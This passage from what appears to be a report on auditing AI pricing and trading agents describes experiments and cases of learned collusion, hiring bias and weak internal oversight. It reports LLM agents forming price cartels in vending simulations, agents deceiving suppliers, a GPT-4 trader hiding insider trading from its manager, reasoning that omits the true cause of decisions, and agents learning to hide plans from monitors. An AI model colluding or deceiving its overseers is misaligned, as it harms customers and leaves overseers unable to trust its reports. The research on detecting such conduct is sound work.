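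Earnest settled without admitting the allegations, and agreed to a programme that other lenders could copy. It must test its models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep records of each model's training data, settings, test results and dates of use, and, for each applicant, the model's inputs and prediction, how Earnest used the prediction, the price offered and whether the borrower repaid. With those records, the company could run nearly all the comparisons above on an old version of an agent. The settlement also bans two known proxies, the college default rate and the college's rank, as inputs. A model could still find others, so the yearly tests are probably more useful than the ban.

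### Different prices are not always discrimination

An agent that sets a separate price for each customer may look discriminatory when it is not. Different prices are generally legal in the United States unless they amount to disparate treatment or, where the law covers it, disparate impact. For example, charging Black customers more for umbrellas because they are Black is illegal under a civil-rights law on contracts. Charging more to customers who never compare prices is usually legal, even if those customers are older than average. The rules for loans and housing are stricter.

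Whether customers know that prices are personalized is a separate question. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, voted 2-0 on August 19, 2026, to seek comments on a draft policy. The draft, *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), acknowledges that Congress has not given the FTC power to ban personalized prices outright. But it states that where people expect everyone to pay the same price, a seller that uses their personal data to set prices should disclose that it does so, on what basis and with what types of data, and that failing to do so is likely to be unfair or deceptive under existing law.

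An agent rewarded for profit might learn the strategies in the draft's examples by itself. In one, a grocery chain charges more to deliver milk to a home with several children. In another, a ride-hailing company charges more to people who don't have a competitor's app. Neither example depends on race or sex, so a company that tested only for discrimination would miss both. Disclosing everything wouldn't rule out discrimination either. New York and New Jersey have their own laws on personalized pricing, according to WilmerHale.

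On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices. The FTC also wants to know how ride-hailing and delivery companies set workers' pay, because they may base offers on drivers' phone use or the payments drivers previously accepted (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The companies had 45 days to describe the inputs, tools and procedures they use. The FTC issued the orders for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

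An earlier test of Instacart shows how little outsiders can learn from prices alone. Consumer Reports and two other groups had volunteers shop for identical baskets at the same time, and analysed 193 of them. About three quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and totals differed by about 7% on average, according to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. Instacart said it had assigned customers to prices at random without using personal data, and the test could not show whether this was true.

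Instacart could check from its records whether prices were assigned at random. If they were, customers' ages, neighbourhoods and past purchases should predict the price they saw no better than chance. Any other company with a pricing agent can run the same test. If those details do predict the price, the company knows it is personalizing prices, whether or not anyone decided to, and can then compare what different groups pay.

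## Can the strategy be found in the agent's reasoning or inside the model?

The tests described so far judge an agent by its prices, orders and decisions. An agent that runs on an LLM also writes out reasons before it acts, and a company can read them. Sometimes these reasons describe an illegal plan plainly, but they can also leave out what drove the decision or make it sound like ordinary business. A company that has the model itself can also examine the activity inside it, though researchers have tried this mostly on problems other than collusion and market manipulation.

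### What pricing agents write

The GPT-4 pricing agents mentioned earlier come from an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The experiment used the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues. Each run had two sellers and lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received its instructions, its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so the agent also received the plans and insights it had written the round before. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new plans and set a price. The agents couldn't message each other, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer program.

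Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, either of which a manager could easily write. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit and to explore many pricing strategies. One added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other allowed risky or aggressive experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

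Over 21 runs of each version, prices ended above the competitive level with both wordings. They were much higher with the profit wording, and the two sellers together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When asked, agents with the profit wording also knew that a lower price usually sells more, so the other wording hadn't given agents any new information. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

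The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which only 239 mentioned a price war. Software that compares the meaning of sentences classed 221 of the 239 as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit wording, which also charged more.

To test whether the plans affected the prices, the economists went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence, such as one beginning "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". Then they had the agent set its price again. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by an average of 0.039 compared with the original runs, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the notes may have had its own effect, but that can't explain why the two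 kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

A company can do the same with its own agent. It saves the agent's state, replaces a suspicious plan with a neutral one, and compares the prices over many repeats. If the prices don't change, the plan probably wasn't keeping them high.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The wording again affected prices, which ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit wording and 29% with the other. One group of sentences, about cooperative pricing, stability and mutual optimization, was almost nine times as common with the profit wording. The DeepSeek agents set lower prices overall than the GPT-4 agents but mentioned price wars in far more sentences (1,610). A number of price-war mentions that would be alarming from one model may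 therefore be normal for another.

Garra then added to the instructions a warning that the market was monitored. With the profit wording, the average collusion index, measured on prices, was 0.24 in seven runs with the warning and 0.57 in seven runs without it. Six of the seven warned pairs still ended above the competitive price. A warning may be worth adding, but the company would still need to check the prices.

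Asking the agent is even less useful. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running a version of GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude if it helped set their prices. It replied, "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers or form a cartel." A cautious shopkeeper could get that answer and still end up with an agent that charges close to the monopoly price.

### Agents that fix prices in writing

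When agents can send messages, they sometimes agree on prices outright. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In an arena version, several models run machines at the same location. In one arena test, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that sold water at $3 and wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

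Some later models did the same. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In the arena, against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, a relationship "where I control the supply chain".

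Knowing the law didn't reliably keep the agent from proposing collusion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar schemes, including proposals to set price floors or divide up the products.

The newest models that Andon Labs tested did better on collusion but not on honesty. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three, although they met in only four arena games. All three deceived their suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A company that searched its agent's files only for signs of a cartel would have missed this deception.

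These simulations are little evidence of how often an agent in a real shop would fix prices. There were few runs, and models in the benchmark have been instructed to do whatever it takes to maximize their balance, which is more than most managers would write. But the simulations show that an agent may leave a written record as damning as a human conspirator's. The first texts to check are the messages an agent sends to other companies, because there are far fewer of them than pages of reasoning, and because contact with competitors is central to the law on collusion. Ren and colleagues describe a simulated auction in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Many pricing agents don't need to write to competitors, so their deployers can block such messages.

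### Do the stated reasons match the behaviour?

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether the causes an agent mentions actually drive its prices. They ran nine models, each against a copy of itself, in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used.

For each run, Lee and Park drew two maps of cause and effect. For the first, another LLM read the agent's reasoning and listed every claim that one thing affects another, such as the rival's price affecting the agent's own sales. They made the second from the run's numerical data. If the rival's past prices and the agent's own past prices together predict the agent's next price better than the agent's own past prices alone, this map has an arrow from the rival's price to the agent's. They then scored the agreement between the two maps from 0 to 1.

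They also compared the intentions expressed in the agent's reasoning with its prices. They labeled each round cooperative, competitive or neutral based on certain words in the reasoning, then labeled it again based on the price: cooperative if it was above the rival's last price, competitive if below, and neutral if about the same. The gap between words and prices is 0 if each label occurs equally often in both, and 1 if no label occurs in both.

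| Model | Collusion index | Match between stated and observed causes | Gap between stated and observed intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The other five models, all small and open, earned less than they would have under competition. Sonnet colluded the most, and its explanations of its behaviour were among the least accurate. GPT-5 explained its behaviour most accurately and also kept its prices up. Across all nine models, the correlation between collusion and accurate explanation was −0.30, which could easily be chance. Nine models are too few to rule out a relationship, but GPT-5 alone shows that an agent can describe its reasoning accurately and still charge too much.

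The collusion figures are probably too high. Some of the study's scores exceed 1, which should be impossible. Lee and Park apparently set the competitive and monopoly profits too low. With the profits given earlier for this market (0.223 and 0.337), Sonnet's index would be about 0.79 and GPT-5's about 0.30, while Mistral 7B would fall below the competitive level. The order of the models would stay the same.

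Sonnet's poor match may also have an innocent explanation. In a typical run with three sellers, it settled near the monopoly price within about 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices hardly move, the statistical test can't detect that one seller is watching another. In one such run, Sonnet's reasoning referred to every competitor, but the test found only one of the six possible links between sellers. Sonnet may have described its reasons correctly but had no occasion to act on them, just as the umbrella shops' records contain no price war.

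The measure of intentions has a similar weakness, because two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price would count as neutral.

### What a reader can miss

Lee and Park conclude that a company can't rely on an agent's written reasoning alone to detect collusion. How the company should respond depends on why the reasoning didn't reveal the collusion.

Sometimes an agent's reasoning leaves out what caused its decision. In the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks described earlier, a candidate's race and sex affected the models' decisions, but the reasoning never revealed this and justified each decision by the candidate's qualifications. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to exam questions. The models often used the hints but mostly didn't mention them. Ren and colleagues cite a study of financial tasks in which the inputs that models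 named as important were not the ones that drove their answers.

Omissions like these need not be deliberate. If a developer rewards an agent for trading profits, training favours whatever reasoning comes before a profitable trade, whether or not it explains the trade. To find an omitted cause, the company has to change the suspected input, such as the candidate's name, and see whether the decision changes.

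Reasoning can also be accurate and still look innocent. Suppose the umbrella agent writes, "If I cut to $8, the other shop will probably go to $6, so I'll stay at $10." This is true, and a human manager might say the same. A reviewer who expects a colluding agent to write about cartels will approve it.

An agent may respond to a threat without recognizing it. In another experiment, Garra subtracted a penalty from the agents' profits, without telling them, when prices stayed above the competitive level. With the profit wording, the average collusion index fell to 0.08, but Garra found no clear evidence in the agents' plans that they knew about the penalty. A rival's retaliation could work the same way. The agent would notice that low prices are unprofitable and write that down without describing a threat. Where the reasoning looks innocent, the company has to rely on the price tests described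 earlier, such as the deviation test and the regret audit.

In other cases the evidence is in the text, but no one recognizes it. For example, Sonnet's cooperative language matched its behaviour fairly well, so a reader who knew what to look for could have flagged it. Part of the difficulty is volume. The GPT-4 agents wrote about three and a half sentences of plans per round. At that rate, an agent that reprices every hour would write about 30,000 sentences a year. If it mentioned price wars as rarely as they did, about 80 of those sentences would contain the phrase. A keyword search for "price war" would find them, but it would miss a sentence like "keep prices stable for mutual benefit".

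A second LLM can read all of the agent's reasoning, but the trading experiments showed that the agent's explanation can sway an LLM reviewer. It probably helps to ask the reviewer a specific question, such as whether the agent keeps its price up because it expects a competitor to respond to a price cut. The company can test the reviewer by planting sentences that it should flag.

The company should also rely more on the reasoning its agent writes before it acts than on the agent's reports, because the reports are written for someone else to read. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, working as a share trader, was given inside information. In most runs the model traded on it, then usually concealed this when it reported to its manager.

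If a company trains its agent to avoid reasoning that a monitor flags, the agent may learn to hide its plans instead of giving them up.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

When an LLM reads or writes a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry the information it uses to choose the next word. A company that has the model's weights can record the activations.

One way to interpret activations is to train a probe, the kind of detector that Vaid used. Suppose the company wants to know when its agent is holding its price for fear of retaliation. It collects 500 passages in which a seller does this and 500 in which a seller keeps its price up because its costs have risen. It runs the model on each passage, records the activations and finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

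score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + …

The calculation may have thousands of terms, but it is simple enough to run on every decision. If the score is high when the agent sets a price, the agent's activations resemble those for fear of retaliation, even if it wrote only about costs.

A high score shows that the model registers something, but not that this affects its actions. An agent that has just read about a rival's price cut will register the cut even if the cut has no effect on the prices it sets. Ren and colleagues review an experiment that showed a related limit. A rival changed how market data was presented to an LLM pricing agent, without changing the numbers, and the agent's prices shifted. Probes could identify the runs in which this had happened, but they couldn't by themselves identify the runs with harmful prices.

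To show that the model uses the information, the company has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes too. Karvonen and Marks did this with hiring bias. In several open models, they found the pattern of activations that distinguished candidates of different races or sexes, then held it at the same level for every candidate. The differences in interview rates, which had reached 12 percentage points, fell below 1 point in most cases and never exceeded 2.5, and the models performed about as well as before on other tasks. This is good evidence that the pattern had caused the bias. But they had discovered the bias by changing details in the applications, and looking inside the models mainly helped them fix it.

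Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without first deciding what to look for, as they must with a probe. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of building blocks, called features, using only a few at a time. Because each feature is active so rarely, many stand for something a person can recognize, such as a city or an apology. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

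An auditor could list the features that are active whenever the pricing agent declines to undercut its rival. If one of them is also active in stories about revenge, it would be worth investigating. But the feature labels are educated guesses, and the autoencoder may have no feature for retaliation or may split the concept among dozens of features. Finance researchers have begun to use tools like these. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, researchers linked a model's internal activity to concepts such as risk aversion and could strengthen or weaken those concepts. Other studies looked at earnings forecasts and examples of trading. A firm could try the same with the intention to cancel an order, but it would first need reliable examples of a model that has that intention.

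### Comparing the model before and after training

A company that trains an open model to earn profits still has the model it started with. If the original cuts its price after a rival does and the trained version starts a price war, training produced the difference. The company can also compare the two models' activations to focus on what changed instead of trying to understand the whole model.

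In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. Even when the models read unrelated text, the difference in their activations often revealed what the training had been about. But this trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, so a company may not find one.

The comparison also can't reveal anything that was already in the original model. Fish and colleagues didn't train GPT-4 to set prices, so its reluctance to start a price war came from its general training, and they couldn't tell which part of that training was responsible. For an agent like theirs, comparing the same model under different instructions would be more useful.

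### Can auditors find a goal they don't know?

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a real agent can't be sure the audit didn't miss something. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The model first learned from invented documents that the software that grades AI answers favors odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. It then learned to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and not to admit this when asked.

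The four teams had three days to find the objective. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model questions and read its answers, which is the same access a company has when it rents a model.

This suggests that access matters a lot, but a deployer shouldn't expect the same success. The teams knew that there was something to find, and the training data included documents that described the odd preferences, so a team that searched it well could read about them. The training data of an agent that learned to collude by trial and error would contain only prices and profits.

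*AuditBench*, released in 2026, is a set of 56 models for comparing auditing methods more systematically. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country, and doesn't confess to it when asked. *AuditBench* compares tools by how often an AI investigator finds the hidden behaviour with them. Tools that worked well by themselves often didn't help the investigator, which had to decide when to use them and what their output meant. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only question the model, especially those that use other models to write many varied prompts.

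Behaviours that a model had learned from documents were also easier to uncover than behaviours it had learned from examples. That is a bad sign for companies, since an agent trained on profit learns from experience, not from a description of what to do. But none of these models set prices or traded, so the results are at best a rough guide.

### Models that write nothing

Many pricing and trading agents contain no language model, and some are so small that the company can read the whole policy. Byrd's spoofing agent chose among six actions based on seven yes-or-no facts, so its table holds at most 768 profit estimates, one for each action in each of 128 possible situations. An analyst could go through the table in an afternoon and look for the sequence of actions that makes up spoofing, but would have to recognize it from the profit estimates alone.

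Larger agents use neural networks that produce no text, but probes also work on their activations. A simulated market can supply the labels the probes need. For example, sales may fall because a rival has cut its price or because customers have stayed at home. The company knows which cause applied in each simulated round, so it can test whether the network distinguishes the two.

Testing such a network from outside is usually easier, because the company can run a small model on millions of invented situations with little computing power. Probes become more useful when the network has a memory. Its price may then depend on something a rival did last week, such as cutting its own price, and a test that changes only today's inputs would miss this. The company could use a probe to find where the network stores information about the price cut, erase that information and see whether the agent stops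 retaliating.

Sparse autoencoders are less useful here. A person can label a feature in an LLM by reading the text that activates it, but would have to label a feature in a trading network from thousands of rows of prices and orders.

A company can also choose an agent that is easier to read. Ren and colleagues point out that some LLM agents write trading signals as formulas instead of placing orders themselves, and a person can inspect these formulas and test them on past data. A formula that places orders and later cancels them would be easier to scrutinize than a model with a billion weights that does the same.

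### What a company can't do with a rented model

A company that rents its model usually can't use methods that look inside it. As Ren and colleagues note, inspecting a model requires its weights or at least the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Vendors of the leading models don't release the weights, and some provide only a summary of the model's reasoning. A summary is even further removed from the decision than the reasoning itself, and it may leave out the sentence that would reveal the illegal strategy.

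The company can't solve this by inspecting an open model instead of the rented one. Given the same instructions in the same market, Lee and Park's models ranged from near-monopoly pricing to selling below cost, so what one model has learned is a poor guide to what another has. The company could ask the vendor to run a probe on its agent's decisions, but someone would have to supply examples of the conduct to look for, and the company would have to trust the vendor's report of the result.

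The company can still keep everything that its agent reads and writes, including its instructions, plans, stored notes and messages. It can delete a plan or reword an instruction and see whether the price changes. It can also question the agent in many different ways, the approach that worked best in *AuditBench*. If the company thinks it may need to look inside the model later, it has to choose one with open weights before deploying the agent. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best rented ones.

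## Who inside the company is placed to notice?

Most of the tests described so far begin with someone suspecting the agent. That person has to see enough to become suspicious, understand what they have seen, and be willing to report it. In many companies, no one is in a position to do all three. The engineers know how the agent learns, the pricing team knows what it charges, and the lawyers know what the law forbids.

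### More witnesses, each with a piece

In his May 2026 speech, Glad argued that collusion through software has more witnesses than a traditional cartel, which might involve a handful of executives with strong reasons to keep quiet. An algorithmic arrangement tends to be visible to the engineers who built the tool, the data scientists who chose its training data, the product managers who approved its design, the account managers who sold it to competitors and the compliance staff who reviewed it, "if they were consulted at all".

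Suppose everyone who knows about an arrangement has a 10% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, if three executives know, and 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, if twelve people know.

That calculation assumes that each of the twelve understands what is going on. According to Morrison Foerster, Glad said in a second speech, on September 22, that an algorithmic arrangement can involve so many kinds of employee, as well as outside vendors, that no single employee may have the full picture. He was talking mainly about arrangements that people had made, and when an agent learns to collude on its own, there may be no one who knows.

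At the umbrella shop, the engineer has seen in the training log that profit was poor for several days after each price cut. The pricing manager has noticed that the shop next door no longer holds sales. The bookkeeper knows that margins rose a few months after the shop started using the agent. Each of these facts has an ordinary explanation, and unless the three employees share what they know, none has much reason to worry.

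### The people who build and use the agent

Engineers and data scientists are best placed to examine the agent itself. They know its reward, can read its training history, and could test in an afternoon how its frozen policy responds to a rival's price cut. But they might not recognize the result as a legal problem. If the agent has stopped cutting prices because cuts lose money, it appears to be working as intended. They would probably recognize discrimination sooner, since many data scientists have at least heard of fairness testing, while few have reason to know how economists define collusion.

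Speaking up may also hurt them. Their managers judge them by how well the agent performs, and a fix can be expensive, as Byrd's remedies for spoofing were. Glad added that the possible witnesses he listed could face charges themselves if they broke the law. The risk of charges is a reason to raise a concern early, but it could also deter a nervous engineer from running the test.

The pricing team sees less of the agent but more of the market. An experienced pricing manager knows which competitor usually discounts in spring and would notice if it stopped. The manager may also have run a deviation test by accident. If someone overrides the agent to clear old stock and the rival responds with a week of very low prices, the team has evidence about the rival's agent that it could not have got from a simulation, but it will usually conclude only that overriding the agent was a mistake.

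The team's pay can discourage it from investigating further. Suppose the agent adds $1 million a year to profit, and four people share a bonus of 4% of that. Each gets $10,000 a year for as long as nobody finds anything wrong. A trader with a profitable algorithm has the same incentive, often with a much larger bonus.

Product managers choose the agent's goal, approve its data sources and decide what counts as success, so they are the people most likely to know that a vendor's "local demand score" uses competitors' sales. A product manager may also have written the sentence about protecting margins that pushed an LLM agent towards high prices. But they would have to recognize a problem in their own decision, probably with a launch date approaching.

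People who report wrongdoing to outsiders have often suffered for it. A 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than any other group in the study. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Asking a colleague to rerun a pricing test is much less dangerous than accusing a company of fraud. But an employee who suspects an agent usually has weaker evidence than one who has found false accounts, and the accusation can easily be wrong.

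### The people whose job is to check

Compliance and legal staff would be the quickest to recognize a violation described to them, but they rarely see the agent's learned policy or its training log. They see contracts, company policies and complaints. Their usual methods are also designed to detect violations by people. Morgan Lewis' *Analytics and Whistleblowers Are Transforming Cartel Detection* (2026) lists software that searches staff messages for phrases such as "don't undercut". This could catch two sales managers fixing prices, or an LLM agent that writes to a competitor if the company includes its messages in the search, but not an agent whose strategy exists only as a table of profit estimates.

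The law firm also describes tools that track prices across products and regions and flag unexplained movements that parallel competitors' prices. These would at least flag the umbrella shops, though they would also flag many innocent ones. Compliance officers have better incentives than the pricing team because finding problems is part of their job. But they depend on the business for information, and the business is likely to stop sharing it with an officer known for delaying every launch.

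Large banks also have model-risk reviewers, specialists who examine models built by others. They come closest to being the right people to notice an illegal strategy, because they can understand a learned policy and have formal authority to question it. But they usually check whether a model is accurate and reliable, rather than whether its strategy is legal. Most retailers have no such reviewers.

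Internal auditors work for the company but normally report to its board, so they have less to fear from the pricing director than almost anyone else. The Institute of Internal Auditors describes their role in banking as assessing the bank's whole system for managing model risk. In that role, they review the procedures broadly but look at any one agent only occasionally. If the procedures omit a test for retaliation, an auditor could confirm that staff followed them perfectly and still miss an agent that retaliates.

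### Customers, directors and the vendor

Customer-service staff hear about outcomes that look unfair to customers. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. By his account, the customer-service staff couldn't explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. New York's financial regulator then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants. In 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, though it criticized how the bank had handled customers' questions.

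The staff who took those calls could not have settled the matter, but they could have passed on the pattern. Complaints reveal some kinds of conduct better than others. Spouses can compare credit limits, and neighbours can compare prices. But customers rarely complain that two shops charge the same price, and a woman who never saw a job advertisement can't complain about it.

The board has the most authority but the least detail, since it sees quarterly results and whatever the managers choose to report. Directors are unlikely to question a rise in margins that the chief executive attributes to better software, though they have a legal reason to do so. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting legal risks to them, or if they ignore the warnings it produces.

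If the company rents its agent, several of the people on Glad's list work for the vendor, including the account managers who sold the same tool to competitors. A vendor that sets prices for both umbrella shops has both policies, so it could run the full deviation test or draw the strategy graph, which neither shop can do alone. It would have to report the result without revealing how either shop's agent sets prices, but that seems manageable. The larger obstacle is that the vendor could lose both customers if the result is bad.

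In its 2024 complaint against RealPage, the Justice Department alleged that the vendor's pricing advisors monitored whether landlords complied with the software's recommendations. The advisors saw many competitors' prices and knew how the software worked, but by the government's account their job was to keep landlords following it.

### How a learned policy falls between three lines

Many companies divide responsibility for risk among three lines. The first is the part of the business that uses the agent, which is responsible for the risks it creates. The second is compliance and other specialists, who set rules and oversee how the business follows them. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two. This works reasonably well when a person proposes something risky, because the proposal has to pass through the second line and the third can later inspect the paperwork.

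A learned policy can pass all three lines without anyone being careless. Suppose the umbrella shop grows into a company with all of these departments. The pricing department looks for losses and mistakes and finds neither. Compliance asks whether the agent uses competitors' confidential data and whether anyone has discussed prices with them, and the answer to both questions is no. Audit confirms that the department filled in the form and that compliance approved it. Nobody has asked what the agent would do if the rival charged $8, because the pricing department doesn't see this as a legal question, compliance doesn't have the frozen policy, and audit checks only the procedures that exist.

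Timing widens the gap. The second line usually acts when someone requests a change, such as a new supplier or data source, but an agent that keeps learning can change its strategy without any request.

### What bank regulators expect

Regulators have had formal expectations for how banks check their models since 2011. In April 2026, three American regulators replaced these with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both versions center on effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve wrote in the older version that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". The new definition leaves out incentives and lists expertise, independence and enough standing in the organization to bring about a change. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026)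 compares the two wordings.

The regulators still mention incentives in a passage on governance, where they give the misaligned incentives of development and validation teams as an example of a conflict of interest. But the old wording came closer to describing the problem with a profitable agent. Even an influential, independent expert may do nothing if everyone, including the expert, benefits from keeping the agent running.

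A more basic problem is that the regulators' definition of model risk doesn't direct these experts to look for profitable illegal conduct. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected. A lending agent that predicts default accurately and raises profit performs as expected, even if it refuses too many Black applicants. A good reviewer could still treat a future lawsuit as a financial risk. The regulators also observe that business managers may question a model's methods, particularly when its results are unexpected, though managers are probably more likely to do this after unexpected losses than after unexpected profits.

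Other parts would help a bank that chose to apply them to illegal strategies. The regulators recommend examining how models interact as well as each model separately, which could expose two trading agents that together create a false impression of demand. They recommend validating a model before its first use, and monitoring it more closely or placing limits on it if an urgent business need delays validation. They also expect banks to validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

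But the regulators leave generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they consider it novel and rapidly evolving. A bank should use its own risk management to choose suitable controls for such systems. An LLM trading agent is therefore outside the guidance, and a bank could argue either way about an agent that uses Q-learning. The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act on violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

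In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues. It said that the regulators planned to formally request information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In June, The Financial Express reported that regulators were already questioning banks about this in private but were not yet prescribing what banks should do. For now, the most detailed American system for reviewing models excludes many of the models most likely to behave in ways their owners don't expect.

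### What antitrust prosecutors ask

The Justice Department's November 2024 guidance on compliance programmes is more relevant, because prosecutors use it in criminal antitrust investigations. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Updates Guidance on Antitrust Compliance Programs* (2024), they will ask whether the company's risk assessment covers AI and algorithmic revenue-management software, and whether compliance staff understand the tools. Compliance staff should also take part in deploying the tools, as Baker McKenzie (2024) note, and the department now applies the guidance to civil investigations too.

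The expectations continue after launch. DLA Piper's *DOJ’s updated antitrust compliance guidance focuses on AI, ephemeral messaging* (2024) quotes passages about monitoring or auditing the use of such tools and being able to "detect and correct" their decisions. That is the right expectation for an agent that keeps learning, but the company still has to work out which test would detect the problem.

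A company could do well on several of these questions just by inviting a lawyer to the launch meeting. Glad seems to have had this in mind when he said that antitrust review "cannot be ceremonial". In his view, a company doesn't have a serious antitrust programme if no one there understands how its pricing technology works, and "We just follow the model" is not a control. In September he also advised companies to document the review as it happens, according to Morrison Foerster. Besides having something to show prosecutors, a company needs a dated record of what the agent did in a test to tell a year later whether its behaviour has changed.

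Nobody seems to have counted how often compliance staff review pricing agents. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises on compliance, writes that many companies still rely mainly on passive training for antitrust compliance, but it gives no figures and has an interest in saying so. The limited evidence from related fields, such as the British review of trading firms and the allegations about Earnest's missing certificates, is not encouraging.

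### Amazon found the bias and ended the project

Amazon's recruiting tool is a well-known case in which staff discovered what a model had learned. According to a 2018 Reuters report by Jeffrey Dastin, which cited five people familiar with the project, a team of about a dozen began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the software was marking women down for technical jobs. It penalized résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges.

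The engineers made the software neutral towards those words, but they couldn't rule out that it would find another way to sort candidates by sex. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

This bias was easier to discover than most. The people who built the tool could read what it had learned, because its clues were English words, and they didn't need a lawyer to tell them that penalizing the word "women's" was a problem. Amazon also gave up little by ending the project, because the tool worked poorly. Reuters reported that it often recommended unqualified people, that its results seemed almost random, and that executives had lost hope in it. Even so, more than a year passed between finding the bias and disbanding the team, and we can't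 tell from this case what would have happened to a biased tool that worked well.

### At Two Sigma, knowing was not enough

Staff can notice a problem that nobody has to fix, as happened at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades with computer models. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, found in January 2025 that employees had recognized weaknesses in some of the firm's models by March 2019. The firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it otherwise wouldn't have made.

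The SEC faulted the firm for failing to adopt written procedures to deal with the weaknesses and to supervise the employee. It also found that the firm had violated a whistleblower protection rule by requiring departing employees to declare that they had not complained to any government agency. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out, and paid $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. Federal prosecutors later charged the employee with fraud, alleging that he had altered the models to make his work look more valuable and increase his pay.

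In the Two Sigma case, a person exploited weak controls to change the models, rather than an agent learning an illegal strategy. The case is still a warning to any company that believes its engineers would speak up. Some of Two Sigma's staff knew about the problem and many others could understand it, but the firm had no rule that made someone responsible for dealing with it by a deadline.

### When the people who know are content

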